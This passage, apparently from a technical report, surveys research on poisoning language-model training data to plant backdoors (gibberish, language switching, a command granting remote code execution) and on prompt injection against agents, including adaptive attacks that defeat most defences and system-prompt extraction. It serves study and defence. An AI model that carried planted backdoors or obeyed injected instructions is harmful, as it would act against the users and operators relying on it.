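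The theorem doesn't cover what makes refusal hard in practice. The wrapper on the line has each prompt's exact score, but a real classifier has to estimate it, and an attacker can keep searching for prompts that the classifier gets wrong.

### Designs that both results exempt

Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks joined by a narrow interface, models with hard rules that keep untrusted positions out of control decisions, and systems in which software outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call. Bhatt and colleagues' exemptions are broader and include output filters, human review, changes to the model's architecture and combinations of defences. They also include safety training, which Pant and colleagues say cannot give a guarantee.

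Neither result, then, rules out a model built to keep the sources apart or a decision made outside the model. Pant and colleagues mention an early example of such a model design, ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which gives instructions and data different embeddings. That would help a model identify where a sentence came from. But by Pant and colleagues' argument about attention, the letter would still influence the tool call, so different embeddings would not be enough without some restriction on what the letter can affect.

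The trading firm could make some decisions outside the model. For example, its mail software could refuse to send an invoice to any address that is not in the customer's account record, whatever the model produces. This rule would stop the letter that asks for the latest invoices, but not a letter that gets the assistant to tell a real customer, at the right address, that the firm's bank details have changed. Neither theorem applies to such a rule, and a later section covers experiments with designs of this kind.

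## Experiments with poisoned training data

The toy model suggested that an attacker might need a fixed number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data the training set contains. Before October 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If success depends on that percentage, large models are hard to poison, because the attacker needs more poisoned data whenever developers add clean data. Even 0.001% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens is 100 million tokens.

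### Poison as a share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of whether poison in pretraining data survives the later training that makes a model a chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned, then gave them ordinary post-training on clean data. Three of the four attacks used a trigger, each with a different aim: to make the model answer in gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain confidential text), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and tried to bias the model's answers to particular comparisons, such as which of two brands makes the better printer.

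With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The attack on refusals failed because safety training overwrote it, although the trigger still often made the model produce broken text. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison tenfold, to 0.01%, the gibberish attack worked about as well, and at 0.001% it still had a clear effect.

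However, every model in this experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% was always 1 million tokens. The results therefore could not show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens or their number.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their proportion by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller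 models on half and double that amount of data, for eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, training 72 models in all.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

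The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, an average of 1,680 each. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than 20 times smaller. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

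Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published its intermediate versions, and resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoned examples that taught it to make the switch. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

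The number of poisoned examples needed also depended somewhat on how they were spread across training. Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the parameters once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. This fits the toy model, in which each poisoned example got its own step, so fifty examples that share one step should have less effect than fifty with separate steps.

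### The number needed in fine-tuning

The trading firm's correspondents can reach its fine-tuning data, where an attack needs fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also trained that model to switch to German in response to the trigger. For the German attack, the success rate was the share of test responses with the trigger in which the model changed language. It passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

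The learning rate mattered more than the clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning-rate setting sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the German results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

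Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 1. The size of the dataset has much less influence. If the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, β has to rise by only about five to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the weak dependence on *n* is more trustworthy than the exact constants.

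For the trading firm, a few dozen planted letters would be a better first estimate of what an attack requires than a percentage of its archive. The firm's training settings could make the actual number several times higher or lower.

### A backdoor that produces commands

Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues say they did not show that an attack could last through realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison, then turned each model into a command-line agent, which answers a request with commands for a computer to run. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages: example answers, preferences between pairs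 of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. The planted behaviour was to issue one fixed command that would let an outsider run code on the user's machine.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it in something the agent will read. An ordinary-looking trigger can appear in a user's own request, in which case the attacker does not need to deliver anything after training. For each kind, they wrote about 1,000 test prompts on topics that the poisoned documents did not cover and ran the agent 32 times on each prompt. A run counted as a success if the output contained the planted command.

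The results after all post-training were as follows. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Successful single tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary-looking | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
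| Ordinary-looking | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The averages rise with model size in every column, but individual runs vary a lot. With the ordinary-looking trigger, even the lowest result from a 4-billion-parameter model was higher than the highest from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the rare trigger, the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap, so the trend is less certain.

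Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure is closer to the risk in any one request. The two figures also show that the backdoor works unevenly. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5%, which means most prompts never set off the command and the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts or in the more strongly affected runs.

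Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never revealed the backdoor. They never produced the command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on versions of the rare-trigger test prompts with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it. Benchmark scores would also have given a buyer no reason to suspect the poisoned models. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, they matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of the standard requests, against 11.9% for the clean agent.

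The success rates in the table come from the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the other, the 4-billion agent's 32-try rate was only 3.2% for the ordinary-looking trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. A poisoned share of 0.1% therefore does not guarantee success, and an attacker who cannot test the result might choose the less effective method. Hu and colleagues judge the more effective documents to be harder to filter out.

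### How the amounts compare

Of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million, about 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts. Their closest match to Souly's amount was a run at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. In that run, which used the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. With the same set-up at 0.1%, those rates were 20.0% and about 4%.

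The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but the 1.4% rate with the trigger corresponds to about 14 prompts out of 1,000, from a single training run. In a run with twenty times as much poison (a poisoning rate of 0.01%), the agent produced the command slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise between runs.

When Hu et al. lowered the number to 250 documents, every run gave 0%, including one at 0.00005% with the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-looking trigger. This doesn't contradict Souly's result, because Hu's documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, the 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly's.

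With roughly the same number of poisoned tokens, the gibberish backdoor took full effect in models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the command backdoor barely appeared in an agent with 4 billion. One difference is that Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor before any post-training. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, trained on 1 million poisoned tokens, survived post-training. A specific command may also be harder to learn than gibberish, particularly when the agent has to produce it in a conversation format that the poisoned documents never used. Nobody has yet varied the difficulty of the behaviour while holding everything else constant.

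The evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough is strong for gibberish and for switching language, but unsettled for commands. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger at all three model sizes, each with a different amount of clean data. The 32-try success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of poisoned documents, nor their share of the training data, nor the size of the model explains that order. Each figure comes from one run, and the 20.8% is higher than the rate in any of the middle model's three main runs, which had ten times as much poison.

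### The distance from a commercial model

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest one with a planted command had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues note that leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger. They expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, but they are extrapolating from three sizes. Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference when the number of poisoned documents was fixed, and Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable only to the attack that extracts prompts. None of the three groups found evidence that size protects a model. Commercial developers also often train models on selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this phase on planted behaviour is unknown.

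The planted behaviours were simple too. A coding agent that quietly added a security flaw tailored to each program would be more worrying than one that repeats a fixed command, but it would also have to learn much more than a string. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data could plant such a behaviour as durably as a simple one.

Finally, all three teams put the poison directly into the training set at random positions. A real attacker would first have to publish it, and it would then have to get through the developer's collection and cleaning of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies that step by following planted web text through crawling, extraction and filtering. The laboratory experiments tested what a model learns once poison is in its training set, not whether anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

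### Filtering the training data

Developers already filter web text for quality, which would probably remove some poison. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, but they expect poison written in fluent English, such as biased product comparisons, to pass most filters.

Two papers from 2026 found that poisoned fine-tuning data can evade defences. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports on three text anomaly detectors, which look for examples that differ from the rest of a dataset. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers. Most detector configurations found none of them, and one of the better configurations found 40%. *Phantom Transfer* covers defenders with much more information, including some who knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted, and concludes that poisoning can survive defences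 applied to the data.

Filters can do far better on other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text pairs that removed, on average across 19 poisoned datasets, 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. Three competing filters removed an average of 7% to 47% of the poison. One likely reason is that a filter can compare a caption with its picture, whereas a web page has no second version of its content to check against.

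Even a filter that good would have trouble with an attack that needs only 250 documents. Suppose a filter catches a share *r* of poisoned documents, whatever they contain. To get 250 through, the attacker has to plant

$$N = \frac{250}{1-r}$$

If a filter catches 40% of poisoned documents, an attacker must plant about 417 to get 250 past it, which is hardly more work than planting 250. If it catches 98.4%, the attacker must plant 15,625, a serious obstacle for someone working by hand but less of one for someone who generates text automatically. In a collection of a billion documents, a filter with TraceGuard's error rates would remove about 246 of 250 poisoned documents, but the developer would also lose some 54 million clean ones.

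### Auditing the finished model

A company that never sees the training data can still test the model. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed an audit for fine-tuned models in which the poison has no trigger and affects one whole type of task. For example, a model might mention the same country whenever someone asks for a short verse. The planted letters that teach the trading firm's assistant to answer one type of enquiry with a full price list would be an attack of this kind.

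The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. It first runs both on prompts from 141 types of task and measures how far their predictions for the next token differ. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$ is the average of log(*p*/*m*) over tokens drawn with probabilities *p*. The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they have no possible token in common. Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large divergence does not prove that the training data was poisoned. The audit therefore searches both models' responses to the three tasks with the largest divergences for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's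 responses and in none of the base model's.

Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit named the right task for 56 of them. Many of the others barely showed the planted behaviour. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses, the audit named the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. The audit's first step was essential, because running the second step alone on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

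Poison is harder to find when the clean training data is more varied. The audit identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models when the clean examples came from 20 types of task, but for at most 2 when they came from 40 or 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8 but took about three times as much work. The auditor also has to think of the right task beforehand. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list of candidate tasks, the audit passed 100 of the 108 models as clean.

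The trading firm could run this audit by comparing its assistant with the model it licensed, provided the supplier reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The audit would not detect poison from pretraining, because the base model would contain the same backdoor. It is also unlikely to detect a backdoor with a secret trigger, since the auditor's prompts probably won't contain the trigger. Kaneko's method of recovering a trigger rule has the same problem.

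### Training the backdoor away

The remaining option is to keep training and hope that the backdoor fades. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "persistence" to mean how well an attack withstands further training and other changes in conditions. Results on persistence vary widely.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, training on clean data weakened backdoors. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, it switched to German less and less often. The decline was slow, and its speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

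They also trained the models on German questions with English answers. This brought the success rate close to zero in Pythia, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know the attacker had chosen German would have no reason to write them.

The clean post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiment had no such target, and it did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent's 32-try success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the rare trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Before post-training, the rates were only 30.2% and 0.4%, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent answers. Clean training therefore made the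 backdoor usable. The first stage alone went through more than 140,000 clean examples five times, so a shortage of clean data does not explain why the backdoor survived.

Whether training removes a planted behaviour may depend on whether the clean examples happen to cover it. Safety training consists largely of practice at refusing harmful requests, and the only planted behaviour it erased in Zhang and colleagues' models was complying with them. This can't be a general rule, however, because in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had deliberately fine-tuned into a model could survive safety training. They used far more malicious data than an outsider could expect to supply. Since a developer cannot count on clean data or on post-training to remove a backdoor, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

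## Experiments with instructions hidden in text

A correspondent can put an instruction in a letter that the trading firm's trained assistant reads, even if none of their letters ever entered the training data. The role labels in the context window are meant to stop the model from obeying the instruction, but how well they work depends partly on how the model represents the source of a text.

### How a model represents who is speaking

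Ye and colleagues measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at each token and estimate the token's role. In ordinary conversations, text tagged as the user's usually also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn the style instead of the tag. The researchers therefore put each passage of web text inside five different sets of role tags in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Because the words stayed the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

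They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probes gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Without tags, the average was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the average was again 85%, and the probes gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text. Although the probes had learned from tags alone, they responded to style, which suggests that the model encodes tags and style in much the same way.

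For agents, the most important case is text that sounds like a user but comes from a tool. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If models relied on the tags to identify the source, the probability of "user" should have fallen to nearly zero. In four open models, it stayed between 76% and 88%.

This measurement also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of attempts where the command registered as least user-like, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered as most user-like.

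That result is only a correlation, because the surrounding text differed in many ways. An experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closer to showing cause. They added fake reasoning, written in the style a model uses before it answers, to harmful requests that six models normally refuse. The models complied with 61% of these requests. When a language model reworded the same fake reasoning in a different style, compliance fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones.

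These findings support Pant and colleagues' assumption that trusted and untrusted text overlap inside a model, but they don't prove it. The probe measures only one aspect of the internal state. The true label may affect other aspects, and better training could strengthen that effect. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

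Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can resist a planted command. The model may represent the text as coming from a web page, or the command may resemble attacks in its training data. The first kind of resistance should carry over to new attacks, but the second may fail as soon as an attacker finds a new phrasing. They conclude that current models depend mostly on resemblance to attacks from training.

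### Measuring an injection

Many of the tests below use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It puts an agent in simulated settings such as office work, travel and banking. Each test case combines a legitimate task from the user with an instruction planted in something the agent will read. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 949 test cases, according to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence covered below.

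Researchers score the planted task and the user's task separately. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the planted task. Task completion is the share in which it finishes the user's task, and researchers measure it with and without an attack. Both scores are necessary because an agent that stopped working whenever it read an unusual sentence would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. An agent can also do both tasks, in which case the user may not notice the attack.

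The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Against the trading firm, this means sending 100 emails, which costs almost nothing.

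Real attempts are rarely independent. If an assistant is immune to a particular trick, repeating it 100 times achieves nothing, and the true chance of success is below 63%. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance can be higher. The formula therefore shows only roughly why a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring, and researchers have to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly.

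### Defences that rely on the model

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that distinguish the user's instructions from outside text and tells the model to treat the two differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads it last. Neither requires training, and a developer can add either to a model that someone else supplies.

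Another approach is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains the model to prioritise instructions by role, with tool output at the bottom. This depends on the model recognising which role a text has, and Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that it may not do this reliably. The further a token was from the start of the context window, the less the model represented it as part of the system prompt, and inserting system tags made no difference. This may explain an earlier finding that long system prompts lose their priority.

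Preference training uses pairs of answers. To make a pair, a developer takes an ordinary request with an accompanying document and inserts an instruction into the document. The preferred answer is the one the original model gives without that instruction, and the rejected answer carries the instruction out. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, is the best-known open model trained this way.

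Detectors leave the main model unchanged. Most are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks, and they block whatever they classify as an attack. Others run a model on the suspect text and check what it does. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the text and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same document, with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the document probably caused the call, not the user's request.

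### Attacks revised to fit the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, retested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. The twelve included every kind described above except a trained instruction hierarchy, and a few were meant to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. The developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of them.

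Against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 95%. The results depended heavily on the model used with the defence. The 1% matches the result for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model that already had its own protection. The table shows results for two commercial models on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 adaptive attempts per case. The task completion figures cover all 97 user tasks, with no attack.

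| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
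| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so that test could not show whether any defence helped. Spotlighting did help GPT-5 Mini against adaptive attacks, though the attacker still succeeded in nearly half the cases. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it cut task completion from 74% to 39%, largely because detectors also block harmless text.

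Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, ten models and five defences. Each challenge used one AgentDojo case. Participants wrote text that the agent would encounter, software judged the result, and human judges handled appeals. Each challenge with a defence was paired with the same challenge without one. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be present. They paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge and between $250 and $8,000 to the overall leaders.

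Contestants and an automated attack both tried 29 combinations of case, model and defence. For each combination, at least one contestant succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them had separate chances and the automated attack had one run. The best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

Often only a tiny share of submissions succeeded, such as 0.2% to 0.3% on GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, but an attacker needs only one success. These shares are a poor measure of the defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it, but differences in who took part or how hard they tried could explain the gap.

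Nasr and colleagues tailored each attack to the defence it targeted and had a large budget, so their success rates show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than how often an attack in a typical email would work. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they stop many unsophisticated attacks.

### A test in which only an output check held

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. They put three secrets, including an access code, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them by talking to the chatbot. The attacker worked in rounds of ten messages and learned from the replies. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks.

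All five single defences that depended on a model failed. The filter on incoming messages failed first, in round 39, and the security rules at both ends of the prompt failed last, in round 277. The two configurations that never leaked both had an output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Each of these configurations went through three runs of 5,000 attacks.

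The result is weaker than it sounds because the filter and the scoring checked for nearly the same thing. The scoring counted a leak when a reply contained a secret or a long enough stretch of the system prompt word for word, and the filter blocked replies that contained such text. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards or put a space between its letters, the reply could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The zero therefore shows that code enforces the rule written into it, which is valuable, but it does not show that no secret could get out.

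The claim that all the model-based defences broke also has an exception. When Deep and colleagues combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret. The highest score was 0.1, and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.3.

Six of the seven authors give addresses at Swept AI, and the paper recommends that company's tool for checking defences. The seventh is at the University of Michigan. The experiment also covers direct injection by a user, whereas the trading firm's problem is mostly with incoming letters. A filter given three secret codes can recognise them anywhere, but the assistant is supposed to send an invoice to some people and not to others.

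### Training on stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues thought training might still help if it used strong enough attacks. Chen and colleagues tested this idea with SecPO, which makes two changes to preference training. In one of them, another language model rewrote each planted instruction up to 240 times during training to find the version that worked best against the model at that stage. Meta-SecAlign had used only simple, fixed patterns in training.

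The other change was to the quantity that training minimises:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{r(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{r(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π gives the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, given the document with the planted instruction. The reference *r* gives the original model's probabilities for the same two answers. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. The reference is meant to keep the trained model close to the original so that it stays useful.

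Meta-SecAlign takes *r* from the original model reading the same injected document, which ties the new model to one that the attack fools. SecPO instead takes *r* from the original model reading the clean document. A perfectly secure model would respond to the injected document as if the instruction were not there, so SecPO's *r* shows how such a model would behave, even though nobody has one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model gives the preferred and rejected answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 on the injected document, and 0.9 and 0.001 on the clean one. At the start of training, both fractions in Meta-SecAlign's version equal 1, so the bracket is 0. In SecPO's version, the bracket is log(0.1/0.9) − log(0.9/0.001), or about −9. The strength of the training step is σ of minus β times the bracket, which is 0.5 for Meta-SecAlign and 0.71 for SecPO, so SecPO corrects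 this example about 1.4 times as strongly. If the planted instruction had not affected the original model, the two strengths would have been equal.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, then reused the stored attacks to train a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B. On a benchmark of text tasks, with 800 attempts per case, Qwen's attack success rate was 93.7% with Meta-SecAlign's method, 60.9% with the stronger attacks alone, and 13.3% with both changes. On 80 AgentDojo cases, also with 800 attempts each, the attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign's method and 81.3% for the undefended model. Task completion on AgentDojo did not fall.

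The 8.8% represents seven cases. If every attempt had the same chance of success in every case, that chance would be about 1 in 8,700, and the successes would be spread evenly over the 800 attempts, with a median near 400. The actual median was 96, so a few cases were probably much easier to attack than the rest. Another 800 attempts might therefore add fewer successes than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

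This result is much better than those for the twelve earlier defences. Chen and colleagues used the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, and one of that paper's main contributors is also an author of *SecPO*. But developers were again testing their own defence, and the earlier defences had also looked strong until other people attacked them. The AgentDojo tests also included prompt sandwiching, and the Qwen model ran with its reasoning switched off.

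The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In a separate benchmark of 1,838 fixed attacks, 140 succeeded, and in 75 of those the agent also finished the user's task. Chen and colleagues also assume that software marks which text the model should trust, and that the model should ignore every instruction in the rest. They leave open how to train a model to follow only the instructions in a document that fit the user's request. The trading firm needs a model that can do this when a customer asks for a contract to be sent to a colleague.

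### More attacks, weaker training

A larger collection of training attacks does not necessarily produce a stronger defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated tools for finding attacks, both aimed at Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most effective kind succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and in 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

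He and colleagues suggest that PISmith kept rewording the same few tricks, so training on its collection fixed only a few weaknesses. They had a language model sort the attacks by technique and rate how well each tool's techniques accounted for attacks the tool had not produced. For both tools, the ratings stopped improving early. Help Net Security's report on the work, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026), notes that nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement.

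The experiment shows that more training attacks can go with a weaker defence, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. The difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 cases against 11. In three further comparisons, using a second training method and a second model, He and colleagues found differences of only one or two cases, once in the opposite direction. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar result from other research, in which adding training attacks based on just two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

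PIPETTE gives its attack-finding tool an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new technique. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of AgentDojo attempts, on average, against both small models tested. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts succeeded in 0% to 10% of 40 cases, depending on the model and the attack.

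The researchers picked those 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so an ordinary sample might give lower rates. But 10% is only four cases. The attacker also used a model with just 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often. The figures cannot be used to rank PIPETTE against SecPO, because the cases, the models and the number of attempts differed.

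Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower limit on how often attacks can succeed. In *AutoPI*'s tests, an attacker with 150 attempts and a free choice of technique succeeded in 40% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash. When restricted to one particular technique, the attacker succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

### What defences lose

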